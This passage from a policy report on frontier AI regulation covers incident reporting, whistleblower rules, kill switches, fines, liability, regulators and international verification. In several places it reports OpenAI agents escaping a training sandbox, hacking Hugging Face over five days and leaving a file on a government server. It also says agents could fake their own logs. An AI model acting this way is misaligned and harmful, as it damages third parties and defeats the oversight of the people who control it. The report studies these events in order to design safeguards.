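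One objection to a broader definition is that it would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. To address this objection, Arnold and Llerena would have developers send a simple notice while containing a serious event and a full report later, but let them group less urgent incidents into periodic reports. The regulator could change the list of reportable incidents as it learned which ones mattered, and could demand further details.

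That last power would have been useful after the Hugging Face attack. The outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response. When cooperation is voluntary, a company can withhold information its regulator needs. Ziosi and her co-authors say California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

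### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about an incident that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish a "covered employee" for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

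The rules on proof favour the employee. If a company dismisses a safety researcher after she contacts the attorney general, she has to show that her warning was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to each person who makes one, and inform officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in the report.

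But only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents are covered. An engineer in another role who found evidence of such a risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of broken laws but not necessarily warnings about dangers that break no law. Embedded evaluators aren't covered either, because they aren't the developer's employees, even though their work may give them the best view of a problem.

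The high threshold for incidents is also a problem here. If a company had no duty to report the Medicare breach, it didn't violate SB 53 by keeping quiet about it. An employee who warned the attorney general would have to argue that the breach pointed to a catastrophic danger.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, although earlier drafts did. Connecticut's narrower law does protect whistleblowers. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect contractors as well as employees.

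### Who can shut a model down

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to maintain a "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down. SB 53 left out this requirement. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the draft then under discussion required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model, not to maintain that ability.

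The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill that Representative Ted Lieu plans to push in the next Congress, would bring the requirement back. According to Crowell & Moring, developers would have to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, and the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act earlier, when harm was imminent. Leaving the decision to the developer is faster, but a developer might hesitate to switch off its main source of income. A law could let either the developer or an official shut a system down, and require the official to justify the order to a court within days.

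The order should also say what has to stop. Ending one session is enough if a single agent misbehaves. If the fault is in the model, the developer has to stop every copy, including those that customers reach through other companies' cloud services. Revoking the passwords and keys that agents have collected may matter as much, since another program could use them. None of this reverses what an agent has already done. In the Medicare case, the agent created a small test file on the government's server, which would have stayed there even if OpenAI had switched the model off.

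Speed also matters. California alleges that on 20 September, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had left its sandbox, but the training run continued for two more hours until people intervened. The Hugging Face attack involved 17,600 actions over five days, an average of almost 150 an hour, so an agent acting at that rate could take nearly 300 actions in two hours. A useful rule would therefore set a time limit for shutdown and require regular drills. The switch should cut power, network access or credentials from outside the system, because agents that can fake their own logs might also interfere with a control they can reach.

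Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two members of Congress who opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they had no regrets, and Khanna prefers federal regulation. A kill switch alone would probably not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until a week after Hugging Face had stopped them. SB 1047's yearly audits might have helped more if they had exposed the weak monitoring.

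A shutdown order also can't disable copied weights, because a downloaded file works on any sufficiently powerful computer without contacting the developer. A government could order websites to remove the file and cloud companies to refuse to run it. That would slow down people who obey the law or need rented computers, but not a criminal group or foreign state that already had the file and enough chips.

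### Fines compared with a week's revenue

Some violations would earn a developer many times more than the fine. Suppose a developer has revenue of $65 billion a year, about the rate that Reuters, citing one source, reported for Anthropic in August 2026. That is about $7.4 million an hour, so California's highest fine for one violation would equal about eight minutes of revenue, and New York's highest about 24 minutes.

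A week's revenue overstates the incentive to break the rule, because a developer that delays a new model can keep selling the old one. But even if a week's delay cost it only 5% of that week's revenue, it would lose $62.5 million, more than 60 times California's maximum fine, so on purely financial grounds it would do better to break the rule and pay the fine.

A fine of 3% of annual turnover would come to $1.95 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. Its deterrent effect depends on how likely the developer thinks it is to have to pay. If it puts that chance at 10%, the expected cost is $195 million, or about one day of revenue. That is still more than the developer would save by skipping a cheap test, but perhaps less than it would gain by releasing a month before a competitor.

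A fine can therefore deter a violation only if it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of having to pay. If the gain is $62.5 million and the chance of paying is 10%, the fine would have to exceed $625 million. A state could raise the maximum fine, or improve detection through audits and whistleblower protections. An order to stop selling a model is a heavier penalty than most fines. A two-week halt to all sales would cost this developer $2.5 billion in revenue, but would also harm its customers.

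Penalties on individuals work differently from company fines, since managers can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Crowell & Moring cite news reports that Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. Such penalties could frighten staff into hiding their mistakes. Aviation regulators often treat honest reports of errors leniently for this reason, and an AI law could reserve prosecution for people who act knowingly or conceal an incident.

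### Negligence and strict liability

Fines go to the government. Liability lets victims claim compensation, and the prospect of paying it gives a company another reason to be careful.

Under negligence, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a better sandbox costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point, it saves $50 million on average, and a company that does without it has probably been negligent. Victims have difficulty proving this because the company holds the evidence about precautions and probabilities.

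Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to some defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. If it applied to AI, a developer would pay for harm even if it had followed every accepted practice, so it would have a reason to look for better practices and to ask whether a risky project was worthwhile. Critics say this would also discourage useful products and make developers pay for misuse they could hardly have prevented. With or without strict liability, the victim still has to show what caused the harm, which is hard if an attacker used several models.

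California is using other legal theories. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). The suit alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told investigators of more than 80, not all of them successful attacks. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that the suit appears to single it out (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet tested the allegations.

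The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Eighty incidents would come to only $400,000, but the total could be far higher if the court counts each misled consumer as a separate violation. The request for an injunction is more important, since a court order could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. Florida's June 2026 suit over the safety of ChatGPT goes further by pleading negligence and strict liability, seeking up to $10,000 per violation and naming Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

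AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a suit in which British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a school shooting. SB 53 does not require such reports, because its definition of an incident covers the behaviour and theft of models, not warning signs from users.

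Legislators have found liability harder to agree on than transparency. SB 1047 would have made developers liable only for mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, call this modest compared with other industries. They criticise the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing the bill for barely discussing liability. The RAISE Act expressly gives victims no new right to sue, though it leaves their existing rights unchanged.

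The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Victims could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous, and the developer couldn't use its terms of service to avoid liability. Two later bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators.

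The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have kept negligence as the basis for claims but made them easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

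The EU's revised product liability directive imposes strict liability for defective software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, psychological harm, damage to private property or lost personal data, so a company like Hugging Face would have to rely on national law. The directive probably doesn't cover an internal model that nobody has put on the market.

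### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Damages deter poorly when a company can't pay them. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society would gain from spending up to that much to prevent it. But the company can lose no more than its $50 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million a year, and it has a financial reason to spend only a twentieth as much. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because it makes a company more likely to owe damages but no more able to pay them.

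Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, suggests using smaller accidents to correct the incentive. When an accident shows that a developer risked a much larger harm, one it could not have paid for, the court would add punitive damages in proportion to that risk. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, since it did limited damage but could be a warning of worse. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts disagree enormously about such probabilities.

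Compulsory insurance is the more familiar remedy. If developers had to hold cover for, say, $20 billion before training a frontier model, insurers would have a reason to demand good safeguards, because they would pay for accidents up to that amount. They could charge less to a developer that passed a strict audit and refuse one that failed. But if the premium doesn't depend on safety, insurance weakens the developer's incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the accident.

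American nuclear operators already work under such a scheme. Each buys several hundred million dollars of private insurance, and if an accident exceeds that coverage, all of them contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety. The law also caps the industry's liability near that total, so the public bears the risk of any damage above it. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy.

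Insurers have been moving away from AI risks. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, and standard exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. Insurers have little history for calculating premiums, and one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day, whereas a car insurer can expect that most of its customers won't crash at the same time.

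If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would effectively ban frontier development. The government could instead act as insurer of last resort for losses above a certain amount and charge developers for it, which it does not do for most terrorism cover. To set the price, it would need its own estimate of each developer's risk.

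## Who would run the system, and with what staff and money

A government that wants to price a developer's risk, check its safety case or halt its training needs staff who understand frontier models. The United States spends $10 million a year on the centre that tests these models, an amount that a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 80 minutes.

### Who does each job now

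Somebody has to set standards, test models, accredit auditors, receive reports, order a halt and hear appeals. In the United States, the main body for standards and testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department.

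| Job | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards | CAISSI helps industry write voluntary ones | European Commission, through the AI Act and the code of practice | AI Security Institute (AISI) gives advice that doesn't bind companies |
| Test models | CAISSI, if the developer agrees | AI Office, which can demand access | AISI, if the developer agrees |
| Accredit auditors | No federal body; California is about to start | Nobody, though the Commission can appoint experts to test a model | Nobody |
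| Receive incident reports | State offices, such as California's Office of Emergency Services | AI Office | Nobody |
| Order a halt | Commerce Department, through export controls | European Commission | Nobody with a specific power |
| Hear appeals | Courts, with little say over export controls | EU courts | No orders to appeal against |

The entry for California reflects the point in Ramzanali and Lenhart's article that the state will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. The next table compares the four AI bodies with the NRC, the American nuclear regulator.

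| Body | Staff | Money | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Less than a third of AISI's | $10 million a year | None |
| EU AI Office | About 145, of whom 35 to 38 supervise the most powerful models | Part of the Commission's budget | Demand information and access; restrict or withdraw models; fines |
| AISI | More than three times CAISSI's | Roughly $80–90 million a year | None |
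| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 sets no number for AI work | SB 53 sets no amount for AI work | Receives reports; the attorney general enforces the law |
| NRC | About 2,800 | A little under $1 billion a year, mostly from fees on the industry | Licenses, inspects, fines and shuts down reactors |

The British budget is an estimate based on two comparisons with the American centre's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISSI's $10 million at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's budget at almost six times the $15 million that the American centre had this year, when it could also draw on a temporary loan.

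AI regulators need to grow, though not to the size of the NRC, which oversees more than 90 reactors and keeps inspectors at every plant. The think tank IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP thinks the centre needs $26 million for a minimal version of its work and $84 million for all of it. These estimates cover testing and advice, so a centre that also licensed developers and fought them in court would need more.

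The White House has requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2027. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year, although he thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. Congress could charge the industry, as the NRC does. The developer with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in the full $84 million in about 11 hours.

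Money would not give the centre influence over decisions, because nobody in the federal government or at an AI company has a legal duty to listen to it. Transformer reports that the centre's staff seem to have tested Anthropic's models days before the June suspension, but that their findings had little effect on what happened. In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months. The administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into the White House.

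The EU has the opposite problem, with strong powers and a small staff. The unit responsible for the most powerful models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, while AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports 38 new staff. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the work will probably take more than 150 people, and that EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for them. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

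On 29 August, four weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions on safety, security and outside evaluation, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test a model itself. A unit of this size could probably handle one or two such investigations at a time, but perhaps not one for every major release.

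AISI has the testers the system would need but lacks the necessary powers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. Companies cooperate partly because free expert testing helps them, but they would have less reason to do so if AISI found something that would delay a profitable release.

### Four ways to organise a regulator

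Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new agency. They argue that the government has built up "regulatory debt" by relying for decades on laws written for other industries. Their agency would enforce safety testing and transparency, and protect competition and personal data. At its best, a new agency would have a clear duty to protect the public and could pay enough to hire experts.

But a new agency would take time to build and could be easy to disable. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it. In February 2025, its acting head ordered staff to stop most of their work. An agency with as many responsibilities as Ramzanali and Lenhart propose might also spend its first years on disputes about privacy and competition.

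Expanding CAISSI would be faster, because it already has respected specialists and working relationships with developers. Obernolte's bill would write the centre into law, making it harder for a president to abolish. The main weakness of this option is that the centre's duties conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and gives it the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A body that promotes an industry has a reason to overlook its dangers. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up and the NRC took over regulation.

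Some members of Congress have therefore considered moving the centre out of the Commerce Department. The Energy Department has relevant security expertise, but it also has supercomputing agreements with AI companies, so moving the centre there would not entirely remove the conflict.

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them from the business. Such a body could pay industry salaries and update its tests without waiting for Congress. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed one.

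FINRA depends on the government more than this comparison suggests. It enforces securities laws that Congress passed, and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and oversees its work. Even so, the campaign group Better Markets finds "little evidence" that it polices brokers adequately. An AI version would also have far fewer members. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without much effect on its income. If six AI companies funded a similar body equally, expelling one would remove a sixth of its income.

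Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, proposed licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private companies to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that did not achieve the required results.

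This could work well for common harms, because the government could count them. It would learn very little about the risk of catastrophe from a regulator's record. Suppose that developers under a good regulator have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and those under a bad one have a 1% chance. The chance of a clean record after ten years would be about 99% for the good regulator and 90% for the bad one, so the government probably couldn't tell them apart. Developers would also have a reason to choose the more lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid private agencies to rate their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

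A government can combine these designs. Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill under which the American centre would license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one, but would not have to follow its recommendations. In a stronger combination, licensed private bodies would do the testing, and a public agency would assign them to companies and alone have the power to halt a model. Competition between the private bodies could then improve the tests without developers choosing a lenient tester.

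### The White House accord

The American government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

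Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. It also promised to work with an independent outside auditor and to have an independent committee of its board make sure problems get fixed. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* calls this a four-layer system, but the layers can all fail for the same reason, because the company chooses the people in each of them. Managers who wanted to hide a problem could hire a lenient auditor, whose report would then reassure the board. The accord has no standards for auditors and doesn't require anyone to publish their findings.

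The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI also has no penalty for breaking a promise and gives no agency the job of checking compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and, when asked about enforcement, mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, might treat a broken public promise as deception.

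The FTC would find it hard to prove deception if a company had promised only "robust" controls. It would have an easier case against a company that promised to test every model for 30 days and tested one for three. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, although it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. The agency is already investigating several AI companies. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

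The best argument for the accord is speed. Six rivals agreed on it in a day, while Congress has debated AI laws for years without passing one on frontier safety. The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps", so Congress could use the accord as a first draft. The accord probably deserves only part of the credit for OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors, because Altman had already promised to admit them. But in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure".

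### Preemption and the November elections

If Congress turns the accord into law, it will have to decide whether the federal law should override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Supporters of preemption argue that a company trains a model once and sells it in every state, so 50 sets of rules would be costly, and the strictest state could in effect set the rules for the whole country. Opponents answer that the state laws are the only binding American rules written for frontier models, so companies might have fewer duties than before if a weak federal law replaced them.

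Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan, by contrast, was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only less stringent state laws, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

Even that version would produce disputes. Suppose the federal law required companies to report near misses within five days, while a state law required reports within 72 hours but only when someone had been hurt. Each law would be stricter in one respect. Congress could avoid years of litigation by telling courts to compare the laws one duty at a time. In this example, companies would then have to report near misses within five days and injuries within 72 hours.

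The FTC has tried to put pressure on state laws without waiting for Congress. In July it proposed a policy statement warning that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers and facing federal action (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). A policy statement can't repeal a state law, so a company could face a state penalty if it didn't change its model and a federal one if it did. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the judge of what is true. The proposal concerns what models tell users, so it doesn't seem to affect SB 53's duty to report incidents.

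Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can still veto their bills. The Democrats also disagree about how to organise Congress's work on AI. WFTV reports that Senator John Hickenlooper wants a separate AI committee, while Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, thinks taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". But Cruz hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk.

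From January, the Democrats can use committee subpoenas, which don't need the president's signature, to demand incident records and question executives under oath. They can also put money for CAISSI into a large spending bill, which the president can't veto without blocking everything else in it.

The elections may matter more in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. More states could therefore copy California's law or sue developers, as California has done. That would give companies a stronger reason to accept a demanding federal law in exchange for preemption. Nat Purser of AVERI, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that she sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress.

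### Capture, secrecy and the public's share in decisions

Any of these regulators could come to serve the companies it supervises, which political scientists call capture. AI regulators are especially vulnerable to capture because most of the experts have worked for AI companies or could earn far more at one. Refusing to hire these experts would leave an agency unable to understand what it was regulating.

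Bank supervision offers some evidence on what makes a regulator lenient. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American state-chartered banks, on a fixed schedule and under the same rules. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. It found no support for the explanation that state examiners were hoping for jobs in banking. The differences were related more to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to resources. This suggests that cooling-off periods are not enough, and that a poorly funded centre inside a department for business is at particular risk of leniency. Alternating examiners from two agencies would at least expose the differences between them.

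Secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to notice. Some details should stay secret, such as a method a model suggested for making a pathogen, but the public can learn that a model failed a test without learning how to repeat the failure. A law could require the regulator to publish a summary of each result within, say, 60 days. Los Angeles County tried something similar in 1998, when it made restaurants display their hygiene grades. Inspection scores rose, although researchers later disputed an early finding that food poisoning had fallen as a result. AI companies might likewise improve their test results more than their safety, so the regulator would have to change its tests often.

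Politics can also influence decisions to halt a model. Transformer describes the June suspension as the outcome of a "war of influence" among advisers and business leaders. One common safeguard is a bipartisan commission whose members serve fixed terms. The NRC has this structure, but Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025, before the commissioner's term ended, so the structure gives less protection than it appears to. Another safeguard is to separate the people who establish the facts from those who give the order. The law could make a halt invalid unless the testers had published a finding to support it. Similarly, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order changes. It reports that others have adopted about four-fifths of its recommendations.

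In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that it will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. The force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The groups it consults will have no vote, and it does not have to respond to them.

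American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and respond to significant comments, but this doesn't give everyone equal influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason and Susan Yackee, 2006) examined over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses asked for, but not in response to other groups. Part of the reason may be that businesses can afford lawyers and technical studies. California's utilities regulator pays the costs of consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions. The groups credit the scheme with large savings for customers, though they have an interest in keeping it. An AI regulator could use industry fees to fund a similar scheme, so that a hospital association or a union could hire its own experts and challenge a safety case before the regulator accepts it.

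## International agreements and how they could be checked

A national regulator has no authority over laboratories abroad. If a model trained in another country escapes its developer's control or helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm may cross borders within hours. States therefore have good reason to agree on common rules, but each is tempted to leave the burden to the others.

### Why states provide too little safety on their own

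AI safety is a global public good because one country can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and nobody can exclude a country from it. Once a country publishes a reliable test for deceptive models, every other country can use it for free. If a company holds back a dangerous model, people everywhere are safer, but only the company and its home country bear the cost.

Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and prevents $30 billion in expected harm worldwide. A country that would suffer a quarter of that harm avoids $7.5 billion in expected harm, so paying for the programme alone would leave it $2.5 billion worse off, even though the world would gain $20 billion overall. If two such countries split the cost, each pays $5 billion and ends up $2.5 billion better off. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore benefit both even if no other country contributed.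 But each would gain more if the other paid for everything, so each needs a way to check that the other is doing its part.

One country's spending on safety can't always make up for carelessness in another. If a dangerous model could escape from any laboratory, everyone's safety depends heavily on the least careful one. A careful country then has a selfish reason to share its safety methods, even with a rival.

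*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) considers whether treating safety as a global public good helps with advanced AI, and looks for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health. The idea doesn't fit all safety work. A bank will pay extra for a chatbot that doesn't leak its customers' data, for example, so companies have enough reason to build one. States need agreements mainly for harms to people who neither sell nor buy the product.

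### The Venice statement

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series that had produced the five red lines earlier that year. Gardels reproduces their three recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

One proposal is an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities. It would make sure that states register advanced models, disclose information about them and set tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance that trigger action. Later, it could set standards and verify that states enforce them. States could refuse market access to companies that don't comply.

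The scientists also proposed a "Safety Assurance Framework" for each country. Developers would have to show their own government that their systems would not cross red lines. If a model exceeded an early-warning threshold, independent experts might have to approve a safety case before the developer could continue training or release it. National rules could differ, but states would try to make them similar enough to recognise each other's approvals.

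The remaining recommendation was for independent funds to pay for research on safety and verification, with their budgets eventually reaching a third of spending on AI research and development. If the industry spent $90 billion a year, the funds would need $30 billion a year, far more than the budgets of today's AI safety institutes.

Market access is the most practical incentive in the plan, because companies that want foreign customers would have to comply. It would be less effective at restraining a government that trained models in secret for its own use. The scientists also left open who would control the body and what would happen if the United States or China ignored its findings. Gardels compares their meetings to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War starting in 1957. He credits those conferences with influencing several arms-control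 treaties.

### What states could agree on

The easiest promise for governments is to warn each other about accidents. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick message from Washington might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that unauthorised access by an AI agent would be likely to trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably trigger a warning on Triolo's view but not on Chan's.

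Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring this, so its officials might have nothing to pass on. A warning also can't prove that a break-in was accidental, since a government could call a deliberate attack an accident.

States could go further and share tests. Scientists from rival countries already agree on some research priorities. Euronews (2025) reports that AI companies and leaders from 11 countries, including the United States and China, attended the conference that led to the first Singapore Consensus, which prioritized research on assessing, building and controlling trustworthy systems. Sharing actual test questions is harder, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain dangerous knowledge. Governments might therefore exchange methods and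 results but keep the questions secret.

Common red lines would commit states to forbid certain capabilities or behaviour. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes a treaty on shared objectives, followed by protocols on urgent problems, including one on global safety and security. States responded similarly to ozone damage, signing a general convention in 1985 and a protocol limiting particular chemicals two years later. This approach lets states begin before they agree on everything, but they could sign the general treaty and never agree on limits.

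An international agency could check whether states kept their promises about AI. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, proposed one in 2021, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites. His agency would spread the benefits of AI while policing its most dangerous uses. Its main prohibitions would cover weapons without meaningful human control and systems that people might be unable to control or contain. But combining these roles would create the same conflict that led the US Congress to split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

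A much stronger agreement would limit training itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe applications. The draft agreement forbids training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American states' threshold, and requires owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. It also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

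Like the pause that Sanders and Casar propose, this treaty would not require anyone to decide whether a particular model was dangerous. If advanced AI turned out to be safe, the treaty would have made countries give up or postpone very large benefits. Better training methods could also make models below the limit dangerous, so states would have to keep lowering it. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. The group acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

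States could instead build advanced AI together. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced systems. Its members would share the benefits and could take more time over safety because they would have no legal competitors. But members would have to trust whoever controlled the consortium, and no outside body would check for mistakes. They would still need to look for secret projects elsewhere.

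### Finding the chips

All but the weakest of these agreements need verification, meaning checks that each side is keeping its promises. Verification usually starts with hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to track than algorithms.

States would begin by declaring their chips and data centres. Inspectors could compare the declarations with factory and sales records. If a manufacturer had sold 1,000,000 chips, but owners declared 960,000 and could show that they had scrapped 20,000, another 20,000 would be missing. An H100 can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so the time that 20,000 of them would need to reach the American threshold is:

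10^26 / (20,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

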